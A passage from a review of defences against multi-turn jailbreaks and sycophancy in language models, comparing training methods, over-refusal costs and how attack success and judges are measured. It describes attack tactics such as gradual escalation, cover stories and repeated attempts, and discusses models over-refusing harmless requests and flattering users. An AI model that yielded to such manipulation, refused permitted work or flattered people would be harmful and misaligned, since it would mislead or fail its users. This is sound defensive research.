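One remedy is to train on conversations instead. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024) introduced SafeMTData, a dataset built with the paper's own multi-turn attack. Fine-tuning on it made models significantly more robust to that attack but somewhat less useful. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues released XGuard-Train, another dataset of adversarial dialogues for SFT. Ma and colleagues left both datasets out of their comparison of defences because they trained every method on identical data. Their results therefore can't show whether either dataset is better than other collections of conversations.

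In 2024, Jiang and colleagues collected 11,200 conversations in which their attack had worked and paired each harmful reply with a safe one from Llama-3.1-405B. DPO on these preference pairs, which they called RED QUEEN Guard, lowered the attack success rate from 19.8% to 1.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 37.9% to 1.3% on the 70B version and from 50.2% to 0.1% on the 405B version. The paper's abstract reports a rate below 1%, but only the 405B model achieved that.

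The test was narrow because the training pairs had covered all 40 of the attack's cover stories, and only the combinations of stories and harmful acts were new. The team also tested reasoning and instruction-following, but those tests would not show whether the model had learned to refuse everyone who gave such a story, including people telling the truth.

The 70B model still had an attack success rate of 26.0% after 11,500 pairs from hh-rlhf were added to its training data. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting goals in the two datasets, which is plausible because many of the rejected replies in hh-rlhf were safe.

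### The turns where risk builds up

A model may make its decisive mistake several turns before it gives a harmful reply. In the tutoring example, writing an opening sentence for each paragraph makes the model much more likely to go on to write the whole essay.

MUSE-D, the defence that Yan and colleagues propose, simulates many versions of each conversation to find turns that often lead to a successful attack. For each turn, it calculates the fraction of simulated conversations passing through that turn that end in a successful attack. When this fraction is above a set threshold, the model rewrites its reply at that turn to be safer, and the original and rewritten replies form a preference pair. The model is trained on these pairs and on pairs from the ends of successful attacks, using the ordinary DPO loss.

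Yan and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to generate the training conversations. On that model, ordinary DPO cut the success rate of their own attack from 36.0% to 3.5%, and MUSE-D cut it to 1.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 78.5% to 54.5% with DPO and 47.5% with MUSE-D. The methods differed most on Qwen against ActorAttack, which comes from the team behind SafeMTData. Its success rate was 57.0% before training, 38.5% after DPO and 14.5% after MUSE-D. Yan and colleagues found little change in reasoning and knowledge, but their main tests don't measure over-refusal.

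Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, judge a reply by how the conversation ends. At a given turn, the model writes two replies, r and r′. The team continues the conversation from each of them and gives the two endings rewards R and R′, which reflect both safety and helpfulness. The loss is

L = [(1/η) × (log [p_new(r) / p_old(r)] − log [p_new(r′) / p_old(r′)]) − (R − R′)]²

Here p_old is the model before the current round of training, and η sets the scale. DPO uses only which reply is better, whereas this loss also uses how much better the conversation ended. If both replies lead to equally good endings, the loss keeps their relative probabilities the same, even if one looks safer.

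An attacking model and the target model were trained in turn over three rounds, with harmless prompts mixed in. The final attacker's success rate fell from 74.5% on the original Zephyr-7B to 23.5% on the trained version, and from 50.5% to 24.0% on Llama-2-7B. The effect on over-refusal is unclear because the text reports an increase of 5.62%, but the published XSTest scores for Zephyr, where lower is better, fell from 0.283 to 0.231.

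### ShallowDefend: a decision before the reply

Ma and colleagues compared MUSE-D and MTSA with their own method, ShallowDefend, in which the model assesses the user's intent and states a decision before it replies. They trained the model with GRPO, using 16 runs of each conversation. In every run, the user's messages come from a fixed script and the model writes all the replies, but only the final turn receives a reward.

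In the simpler version, a rule gives a reward of 1 if the decision is correct and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise. If the rule didn't require a reply, the model could get the full reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. The team knows the correct decision in advance because it built each conversation from either a harmful or a harmless request. In the other version, a judge model scores the reply, and the model being trained has a third option, which is to redirect the user to something safe.

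The table gives three percentages: average ASR over five test sets, ASR on one of those sets (conversations written by human attackers), and over-refusal on XSTest. "Format only" is the untrained model given the rule version's instructions.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR | Human attackers | Over-refusal | Qwen3-8B, ASR | Human attackers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 62.0 | 10.0 | 53.9 | 77.7 | 7.2 |
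| SFT | 24.1 | 44.9 | 14.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 17.6 |
| DPO | 30.6 | 53.3 | 10.4 | 19.8 | 46.4 | 26.0 |
| MUSE-D | 32.8 | 54.7 | 8.4 | 14.3 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| MTSA | 30.8 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 15.2 | 29.1 | 38.4 |
| Format only | 33.7 | 55.7 | 8.0 | 28.2 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| ShallowDefend, rule | 9.6 | 41.5 | 20.4 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 26.4 |
| ShallowDefend, judge | 7.1 | 28.9 | 21.6 | 12.4 | 36.9 | 16.8 |

Both versions of ShallowDefend had a lower average attack success rate than every other method on both models. The next best method on Llama was X-Boundary, which changes the model's internal representations. Its average attack success rate was 13.7% on Llama but 35.4% on Qwen. MUSE-D and MTSA beat ordinary DPO on Qwen but not on Llama, so training on earlier turns doesn't reliably help.

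The other methods may have been undertrained on Llama. On Qwen, DPO, MUSE-D and MTSA hardly changed the model until the team adjusted their settings, for example by raising DPO's learning rate, but the team kept the original settings on Llama. ShallowDefend's lead on Qwen is also less certain against human attackers, where the confidence intervals for its rule version and MTSA overlap, and its judge version's average is only slightly better than MUSE-D's.

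The rule version roughly doubled over-refusal on Llama and more than tripled it on Qwen. On XSB, a second set of harmless requests, it refused 54.4% on Llama and 56.8% on Qwen, up from 30.0% and 15.6%.

The team tested the method on Llama by removing or changing one part at a time. A model that assessed the user's intent but stated no decision did worse against human attackers than the untrained model. Spreading the reward over all turns also weakened resistance. Adding extra harmful conversations to the training data improved resistance to human attackers but greatly increased over-refusal, while adding extra harmless ones reduced over-refusal only slightly.

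The researchers tested whether a model's decision to refuse or comply controls its reply by overwriting that decision. When they set the decision to refuse, every reply from the untrained models was safe, and when they set it to comply, safety fell sharply. The trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones even when the decision was set to comply, so training had changed how they wrote the reply as well as which decision they made.

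The main limitation is that the test conversations also follow fixed scripts. A real user could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or trying another route, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge not addressing attackers who adapt in this way. They also can't explain why the rule version was safer on Qwen and the judge version on Llama.

### TRACE: single prompts, tested over many turns

Li, Li and colleagues trained only on single prompts, but changed which tokens the training emphasised. Different conversations can lead to similar harmful answers, so making those answers less likely after a single prompt might also make them less likely in a conversation.

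For each token j of the safe response, TRACE compares the original model with a copy from which other developers have removed the internal direction responsible for refusals:

r_j = log p_original(token j) − log p_copy(token j)

A high value suggests that the token is part of refusing. TRACE then adds a discounted share of the values that follow:

G_j = r_j + λ G_(j+1)

If "I", "cannot" and "help" have r values of 2, 3 and 0, and λ is 0.5, their G values are 3.5, 3 and 0. "I" ranks above "cannot" because it leads to the refusal. W-DOOR scores each token separately and would rank "cannot" first. TRACE applies an SFT loss to the safe response, with more weight on tokens with a high G.

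In the rejected reply, TRACE selects up to ten tokens whose probability is highest relative to the original model. A second loss aims to make these tokens and their likeliest alternatives less probable, so that the model doesn't simply switch to another harmful wording. The full loss is

L = L_safe + L_rejected + c × ‖∇(L_safe + L_rejected)‖

The last term penalises steep gradients, which discourages large changes to the model. It replaces the harmless examples that other methods mix in.

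The team also proves a bound on R, the expected number of harmful replies in a conversation:

R ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + U

B is the total probability that the original model would give to harmful tokens in the trained model's conversations. Training covers a share ρ of this risk, and Δ measures how strongly it suppresses that share. The term ε allows for differences between single prompts and conversations, and U is any added risk that training doesn't cover. If ρ is 0.8, Δ is 3 and ε is 0.5, the bracket equals 0.31. If Δ is no greater than 2ε, the bound gives no reduction. The experiments don't measure these quantities, so the proof shows how training on single prompts could transfer to conversations, but it doesn't establish that TRACE works for this reason.

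The next table gives ASR in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. An attack succeeds if the judge model labels any reply in the conversation as harmful. In the adaptive attacks, another model writes each user message in response to the tested model's replies.

| Attack | User's messages | Original | DPO | W-DOOR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | Adaptive | 58.2 | 54.8 | 58.2 | 22.1 |
| Crescendo | Adaptive | 56.0 | 64.7 | 62.0 | 31.3 |
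| STAR | Adaptive | 61.3 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 43.3 |
| RACE | Adaptive | 40.4 | 35.6 | 39.6 | 18.9 |
| X-Teaming | Adaptive | 91.8 | 92.5 | 86.8 | 34.0 |
| MHJ | Fixed | 68.0 | 62.0 | 64.6 | 22.8 |
| SafeDialBench | Fixed | 43.4 | 42.2 | 43.2 | 17.6 |
| Mean | | 59.9 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 27.1 |

The mean also fell from 62.3% to 26.5% on Gemma-3-1B and from 56.4% to 27.3% on Qwen-3.5-9B, but only from 47.1% to 34.4% on Qwen-3.6-27B. A fifth model, Qwen-3.5-27B, has the same seven rates before training as Llama-3.1-8B, so one of the two sets was probably copied by mistake. Some results for the competing methods also repeat across models, which makes the size of TRACE's lead uncertain.

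Most of the benefit comes from the weights on the safe response. Removing them raised Llama's mean attack success rate (ASR) from 27.1% to 50.4%, and adding them to ordinary DPO reduced its ASR from 58.9% to 41.3%. Looking ahead helped, but looking too far ahead reduced the benefit. ASR was 43.6% with λ at 0, which scores each token separately, and 40.3% with λ at 0.9. Removing the loss on the rejected reply raised ASR to 34.9%. Removing the gradient penalty lowered it to 20.9%, but also reduced MMLU accuracy by 1.3 points.

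The team measured over-refusal only on Llama, where the share of harmless XSTest requests refused rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. With a weaker gradient penalty, the model refused 12.2% of harmless requests, and the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 31.3%. W-DOOR refused about as many (11.8%), but its ASR was nearly twice as high. With the strongest penalty tested, the model refused 47.5%, and mean ASR was 23.6%.

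The results for Llama are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team explored settings on the same tests it reports. The judge also makes mistakes. In one published example, it counted an attack as successful although the model had declined to write a threat. Li, Li and colleagues point out such errors but don't estimate how often they happen.

### Tactics absent from training

Some resistance carries over to attacks not used in training. After MTSA training, ActorAttack's success rate against Zephyr fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and the Red Queen attack's fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. But Guo and colleagues had taught their attacking model strategies based on existing multi-turn attacks, so the tactics may not have been entirely new to Zephyr.

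With the rule version of ShallowDefend, Llama's ASR was 1.2% on new requests that used familiar attack methods, 3.4% on MultiBreak, a set of conversations from outside the training data, and 41.5% against human attackers. A low ASR on new automated attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a determined person.

TRACE provides stronger evidence of transfer, because its training included no multi-turn conversations and most of its tests used adaptive attackers. Its higher attack success rate doesn't mean it is less effective than ShallowDefend, which was tested only against fixed scripts and judged only on its final reply. Neither method has been shown to work on models above 27 billion parameters, and a persistent attacker can still defeat TRACE. X-Teaming, which used about 70 turns per request, succeeded against Qwen-3.5-9B 95.0% of the time before TRACE training and 76.7%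 after.

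## What resistance costs in helpfulness

Besides making a model reject valid corrections, training it to resist manipulation can make it less useful to honest users in other ways. It may refuse harmless requests, lose general ability, write worse replies, or sound cold and suspicious. Developers need to measure these problems separately, because a fix for one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

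### Four costs

Over-refusal has received the most attention. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace it to the harmless wording in harmful training requests. A model trained with SFT to refuse a request for help making a fake customer testimonial video may also learn to associate "can you help me" and "create a video" with refusing. To test this, the team had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. An "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before SFT on refusals alone and all of them afterwards.

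Preference optimisation can also make a model over-refuse if the chosen reply in every pair is a refusal. This may be why DPO on the Egida pairs led Llama-3.1-70B to over-refuse.

SFT can reduce a model's general ability when a weaker model wrote the safe responses used for training, as happened with Gemini. Preference optimisation can also reduce it when likelihood displacement moves probability to worse text. These losses are often small. For instance, the gaslighting defence lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score by about 1%.

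A multiple-choice test such as MMLU won't show whether a model's replies have got worse. SFT on short stock refusals will teach a model to write them. DPO only widens the gap in likelihood between the two replies in a pair, so it does little to teach the model to write well.

There is much less evidence on whether resistance training makes models colder. SFT on blunt safe responses would presumably make a model blunt. In preference pairs, the replies that give in are often the warm, apologetic ones, so DPO could discourage warmth along with capitulation. Researchers have mostly studied the reverse, how training for warmth affects reliability. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate in their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0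 points when the user stated a belief. This doesn't show that resistance training reduces warmth, but Cheung and Yang found that two models became less warm after training on conversations with disagreeable users.

Users may also like a firm model less even if its tone stays the same. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model's ability and integrity more. A drop in user ratings could therefore mean that a model has become colder, or just that it has stopped flattering people.

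### Two training stages in Hausa

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (October 2026) measured several of these costs after each training stage. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. They machine-translated 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and people corrected 3,000 of the translations. They ran SFT on either the corrected examples or all 10,000, then applied DPO to each SFT checkpoint.

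Gemini judged the replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In the table, helpfulness and refusal quality range from 0 to 1.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT, then DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
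| SFT, then DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

The researchers conclude that SFT taught the model how to refuse fluently, and that DPO solved the over-refusal by teaching it when to refuse. They attribute the loss of quality to DPO's objective, which does not reward fluent Hausa.

However, the DPO models score almost the same as the untuned model. With the smaller dataset, DPO reversed about 95% of the increase in false refusals that SFT caused, and about 99% of SFT's effects on helpfulness and refusal quality. With the larger dataset, it reversed more than 90% of SFT's effects on false refusals and refusal quality.

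A model that had learned from DPO when to refuse would still refuse harmful requests properly. The refusal rate can't show whether the DPO models do, because all five versions scored 100% and the judge counted any harmless text as a refusal, including nonsense. In one published example, a user asks how to steal candles from a shop. The untuned model describes the shop, both DPO models ramble about it, and none of the three refuses. On another harmful prompt, one DPO model's reply is nearly identical to the untuned model's. When asked about a Hausa food, all three switch to Chinese.

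The paper includes only four such examples, but they fit the scores. Most likely, DPO largely undid SFT, and false refusals fell because the model had mostly stopped refusing anything. It is unclear why this happened. DPO penalises movement away from the SFT checkpoint, so a return to the untuned model's wording is surprising, and the lack of an incentive for fluency doesn't explain it. A technical error, such as losing the SFT parameters before DPO, would produce this pattern, but there is no direct evidence of one.

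The other scores also call for some caution. Gemini rated one SFT model's fluent but wrong answer about the food as helpful and high in quality. The untuned model scored 9.6%, which is not a whole number of prompts out of 200, so the team may have tested it on a different number. Still, the larger dataset clearly improved SFT, and the SFT model trained on it seems the best of the five.

### Safety and helpfulness in tool-using agents

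In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), by contrast, most of the effect of safety training survived later helpfulness training. The experiment used agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, instead of chat models. Most of the tasks were legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say what the new dose should be. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and changed the patient's record, but after safety training it asked for the dose.

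The benchmark has 144 simulated tasks, and judge models score safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3. Plaut used DPO to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety (S), helpfulness (H), or both in sequence. The share of the safety gain that survived helpfulness training is

persistence = [safety(S, then H) − safety(H)] / [safety(S) − safety(H)]

Plaut found an average persistence of 0.84 when helpfulness training followed safety training. For example, a model would have this persistence if it scored 2.5 for safety after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.34 after both, because it would keep 0.84 of the 1-point difference. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived the later safety training, depending on β.

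Across the training runs, models that gained more in safety tended to lose more in helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). Training for both at once produced another point on the same line, though that run had fewer training pairs. The tasks don't force this trade-off, since an agent could usually score 3 on both scales by looking up the missing information before acting. The training data included agents that did well on both.

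The trade-off may well carry over to chat, so developers should measure both safety and helpfulness after each stage. The order of training may matter there too. The 84% figure is less likely to carry over, because an agent that asks about the dose is being both safe and fairly helpful, whereas a chat model that refuses a harmful request withholds what the user wanted. Earlier studies of chat models found that even harmless further training can weaken refusals. Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would make the safety gains look more durable than they are.

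### Training on harmless look-alikes

One remedy for over-refusal is to train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill (stop) a Python process. Xue and colleagues made 248 look-alikes from the harmful requests in their training data and compared them with about 22,000 generic instructions. The table gives the results for the uncensored Llama model in per cent.

| Harmless examples in SFT | Maths problems refused | General requests refused | Hard look-alikes refused | ASR on harmful requests |
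|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 0.0 | 5.0 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| Generic | 95.8 | 57.2 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| Look-alikes | 1.0 | 21.1 | 59.2 | 8.0 |

The look-alikes worked far better than the generic instructions but made the model somewhat less resistant. The model still refused more than half of the hard look-alikes in the test. With reinforcement learning instead of SFT, look-alikes cut refusals on another set of harmless requests from 67% to 18%, but the attack success rate rose from 8.2% to 25.3%.

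The result for generic instructions is unusually bad. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on a similar mix of 20,000 generic instructions and 1,000 refusals, and the model still answered 79% of the look-alikes in XSTest. The benefit of training on look-alikes may therefore depend a lot on the training settings.

Adding 250 look-alikes to SFT raised this rate only to 84%, and from 66% to 74% on Qwen2.5-7B. Lu and colleagues argue that refusals spread to look-alikes because the model represents them in much the same way as harmful requests. They added a stage before SFT that pushes these representations apart. Both models then answered 93% of the look-alikes, and their safety scores fell by at most 2 points. The look-alikes used for training came from XSTest itself, so OR-Bench is a fairer test. On OR-Bench, Qwen answered 34% of harmless requests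 after ordinary SFT, 53% with look-alikes added to SFT, and 71% with the extra stage. The extra stage slightly reduced the quality of both models' replies. A judge model preferred them to the ordinary SFT models' replies only about 46% of the time.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had more success with SFT alone in *FalseReject*. When they added 1,300 harmless but harmful-looking requests to 12,000 general training examples, the share of harmless OR-Bench requests that received a useful reply rose from 53.3% to 77.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.6% to 64.7% on Llama-3-8B, with no loss in safety or on MMLU.

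The training replies explain which readings of the request would be safe or unsafe, answer the safe one, and end with a caution. This remedy for over-refusal could make a model seem more suspicious of honest users, and the scores would not show it because the judge counts such replies as useful.

Changes made after training have a similar trade-off. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that rewording prompts or adjusting a model's attention made it refuse fewer harmless requests, but also fewer harmful ones.

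### SafeDPO

Preference optimisation can make a model less safe when raters preferred an unsafe reply because it was more helpful. SafeDPO, introduced by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, corrects for this with labels that mark each reply as safe or unsafe. If the preferred reply is safe, the pair stays as it is. If only the other reply is safe, the two swap places, and if both are unsafe, the developer drops the pair. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, the loss is

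L = −log σ(m − Δ)

Here m is the ordinary DPO margin and Δ is an extra margin that the developer chooses. With Δ at 2, a pair with a margin of 1.2 has a loss of 1.17 instead of 0.26, so it still strongly affects training. The team proves that, under certain assumptions, the best possible model never gives an unsafe reply, whatever the value of Δ. In practice, safety was high for every value from 0 to 20, but a value of 50 reduced helpfulness.

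On XSTest, SafeDPO gave no harmful replies to harmful requests but fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless ones. Four other safety methods refused 1.2% to 4% of harmless requests but replied safely to only 81.5% to 86% of harmful ones. Simply discarding pairs in which the preferred reply was unsafe led to 0.4% over-refusal, but only 26.5% of replies to harmful requests were safe.

On 100 questions, human raters gave SafeDPO's replies 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, compared with 0.43 and 0.868 for the SFT model. Part of the drop in helpfulness is intended, because the SFT model often helped with harmful requests. But GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful method, so developers who rely on a judge model could miss the drop.

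Balanced DPO has since beaten SafeDPO on harmful requests, but its developers did not test for this over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the method avoids it.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe-completions, a method based on whether the answer is safe instead of only whether the model should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with focusing only on refusal, using two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. An earlier model, o3, answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more threatening. A manipulative user can exploit such a model by hiding their purpose.

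Training begins with SFT on three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with good alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The model therefore gains from being as helpful as it safely can.

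*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns models that also take images, shows a difficulty with adding rewards instead of multiplying them. Its reward includes points for safety and a penalty for refusing harmless requests. When the two had similar weights, the model swung between over-refusal and unsafe compliance, so the researchers made the safety weight much larger. Multiplying the rewards avoids this problem, because an unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is.

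Yuan and colleagues gave two versions of a model similar to o4-mini the same amount of safety training, but trained one with safe-completions and the other to refuse. Human reviewers compared the two models' replies to 2,000 prompts, some harmless and some not. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's, and found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. This is strong evidence that a model can be more helpful without being less safe. It also comes from a commercial developer's models, whereas most controlled comparisons use small ones.

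On clearly malicious prompts, the safe-completion model's automatic helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. But the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a reply with safety advice at least 2, so a model trained to add such advice was almost bound to score higher. The safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, although its failures tended to be less severe.

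These comparisons don't test gradual pressure. A developer who uses safe-completions to resist manipulation would need to test separately whether a user can start with a safe general answer and get a dangerous one by asking for a little more detail each time.

Later work has tried to make refusals more useful without weakening them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the decision to refuse unchanged and steers the reply towards explanations and alternatives. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that models over-refuse partly because their reasoning before the reply merely confirms a decision they have already made. For harmful requests, their method gives one reward for exploring harmful interpretations in the reasoning, up to a limit, and a separate reward for a safe answer. When they applied a single combined reward to the whole output, the reasoning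 became more harmful than necessary and replies to harmless requests became less helpful. With separate rewards, their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size that they tested. However, the method trains the model to write harmful reasoning, which a developer would have to hide from users.

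## How resistance is measured

Researchers test a model's resistance by choosing manipulative conversations, running them, judging the replies and checking how the model treats harmless requests. Their choices at these steps can change the result more than the training does.

### Choosing the conversations

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *MultiBreak*, a collection of 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. They trained language models to write the user's messages and tried each script on five models. They kept the scripts that succeeded often enough, rewrote and retested others that succeeded on only some models, and discarded the rest.

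MultiBreak consists of scripts that have already worked. This makes it useful for exposing weaknesses, but its attack success rates are probably far higher than those ordinary manipulative users would achieve.

A collection can also be large without being varied. The Red Queen collection combines 1,400 requests with 40 templates to make 56,000 conversations, but Song and colleagues counted only 656 distinct aims in it. A model that learned to recognise the 40 templates could pass almost all the conversations.

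Training data that resembles the test data inflates the score in the same way. Splitting one collection at random into training and test conversations doesn't prevent this, because the same tactics end up in both. Testing on an attack method left out of training entirely is a stricter check, and testing with real people is stricter still, as ShallowDefend's much weaker results against human attackers showed.

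### Running them

MultiBreak and many other tests fix the user's messages in advance. This makes comparisons fair because every model faces the same pressure, but the messages don't change in response to the model's replies. For example, if a tutoring model declines to write the opening sentence of a student's essay, the script continues as though it had written one.

Other tests adapt the user's messages to the model. In *SPINE* (2026), a sycophancy test of up to 25 turns, a simulated user writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. This is closer to what a persistent user does, but the score then depends on the simulated user's skill as well as the model's resistance. Results from different simulated users are therefore hard to compare.

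### Judging the replies

Researchers usually have a judge model score the replies, because reading every one would take too long. Song and colleagues scored the same benchmark with two judges, Llama Guard (a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for safety tasks) and a small GPT model. People also checked a sample of the replies. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Tested model | ASR, Llama Guard | ASR, GPT judge | Llama Guard's agreement with people | GPT judge's agreement with people |
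|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3 | 26.6 | 77.2 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1 | 48.0 | 79.2 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 63.0 | 92.6 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7 | 69.6 | 77.9 | 88.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 91.3 |

The DeepSeek model is the least resistant of the five according to Llama Guard and the most resistant according to the GPT judge. The human check suggests the GPT judge is wrong here. The judge labelled no safe DeepSeek replies as harmful, but its labels matched the human ones on only 13.4% of the model's replies, so the other 86.6% must have been harmful replies that it labelled safe.

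Agreement can also look better than it is. If most replies are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmful will usually agree with people. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the DeepSeek replies, Llama Guard agreed with people 77.2% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.145. Calling every reply harmful would have produced at least 86.6% agreement on this sample.

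The GPT judge's agreement with people ranged from 13% to 91% depending on which model wrote the replies. SFT and DPO change how a model writes, so a judge that is accurate on the untrained model may be less accurate on the trained one, and the difference would look like a change in resistance. Researchers should check the judge against people on every model version they compare. For multiple-choice questions, they can read the answer probabilities directly instead of using a judge, as Yao and colleagues did to calculate gap and push.

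### Adding harmless requests

The refusal rate is the share of requests of a given kind that the model refuses. A high rate is desirable for harmful requests, while the rate for harmless ones measures over-refusal. XSTest has 250 harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful requests for contrast. Each refusal of a harmless request adds 0.4 percentage points to the over-refusal rate.

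Each XSTest request is a single message, so the test can't show whether training has made a model suspicious of long conversations or of users who mention their profession. A harmless conversation with the same features as a manipulative one would be a better comparison. For example, a pupil could ask the tutoring model for an outline and then, over ten messages, for comments on paragraphs they wrote themselves. A model that has learned to distrust step-by-step requests would refuse this pupil too.

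Harmless tasks also help distinguish resistance from inability. A model that can't do what the user asks will produce little harmful content. The untrained Hausa model, for example, got a perfect refusal rate without properly refusing. To rule this out, researchers can give the model harmless tasks of similar difficulty in the same language. They can also report refusals, failed attempts and harmful answers separately.

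### What an attack success rate means

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. People can easily read too much into a low ASR, as two calculations show.

Suppose a model gives no harmful reply in 300 attempts. Its true rate could still be about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 safe replies in a row is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

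p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass a 300-request test without a single failure about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, if a model has no failures in n attempts, its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a test with 50 requests, that limit is about 6%. The calculation assumes independent attempts, so 300 variations on a few templates would establish much less.

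The second calculation concerns users who keep trying. Sawant and colleagues' two-stage Qwen3-4B had an ASR of 2.7%, which sounds low. If every attempt had a 2.7% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.027)^20 ≈ 0.42

If each attempt independently had a 2.7% chance of success, a user who made the same request 20 times would have a 42% chance of succeeding at least once. But an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.7% across many requests could also mean that 2.7% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case repeating a request would make no difference.

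Researchers use ASR@N, the share of scripts that succeed at least once in N attempts, to measure how much repetition helps an attacker. Song and colleagues measured it for MultiBreak and four older collections. On GPT-4.1 mini, with Llama Guard as the judge, scripts from one older collection succeeded 1.9% of the time on the first attempt and 4.4% within ten. If the attempts had been independent, about 17% would have succeeded within ten. Repetition mattered much more for MultiBreak on the DeepSeek model, where the success rate according to the GPT judge rose from 26.6% to 77.9%. A single-attempt ASR can therefore greatly understate the risk from a persistent user, but assuming that attempts are independent can overstate it.

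### Turn of flip and number of flips

An ASR is based on one verdict per attempt, so it doesn't show when the model gave in. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced two measures that do this for sycophancy. Its test, SYCON-Bench, has 500 conversations with five user turns each. In 100 of them, the model defends an assigned position in a debate while the user repeats the same disagreement. In another 200, the user asks questions based on a stereotype, and in the remaining 200, the user asks questions based on a false assumption.

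After each turn, a judge model checks whether the reply still takes the expected position. The reported turn of flip is the number of turns the model holds this position before first abandoning it, from 0 to 5. The number of flips counts how often the model changes sides from one turn to the next. If a model holds the position for two turns, gives in, returns to it and gives in again, its turn of flip is 2 and its number of flips is 3.

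The table gives averages for some of the 17 models, most of them now old. The team counted flips only in the debates.

| Model | Debate, turns held | Debate, flips | Stereotypes, turns held | False assumptions, turns held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 2.63 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 4.90 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 2.98 |
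| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 | 2.73 | 2.92 |

GPT-4o almost never gave up its side of a debate, yet on average it challenged a stereotype for little more than one turn, so a result from one kind of conversation doesn't carry over to the others. The debate scores also depend on the system prompt. Qwen2.5-7B held its position for 4.02 turns instead of 0.83 when the prompt told it to reason as a third person called Andrew.

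A low turn of flip doesn't always indicate sycophancy. Hong and colleagues took the false assumptions that models had at first failed to challenge and asked the models directly whether each was true. Individual models recognised 51% to 75% of them as false. In the remaining cases, the model seems not to have known that the assumption was false, so training it to resist pressure wouldn't help.

People agreed with the judge on 98.4% of labels for the debates, 86.4% for stereotypes and 81.0% for false assumptions. The comparison covered only DeepSeek-V3's replies, so the judge may be less reliable on replies from other models.

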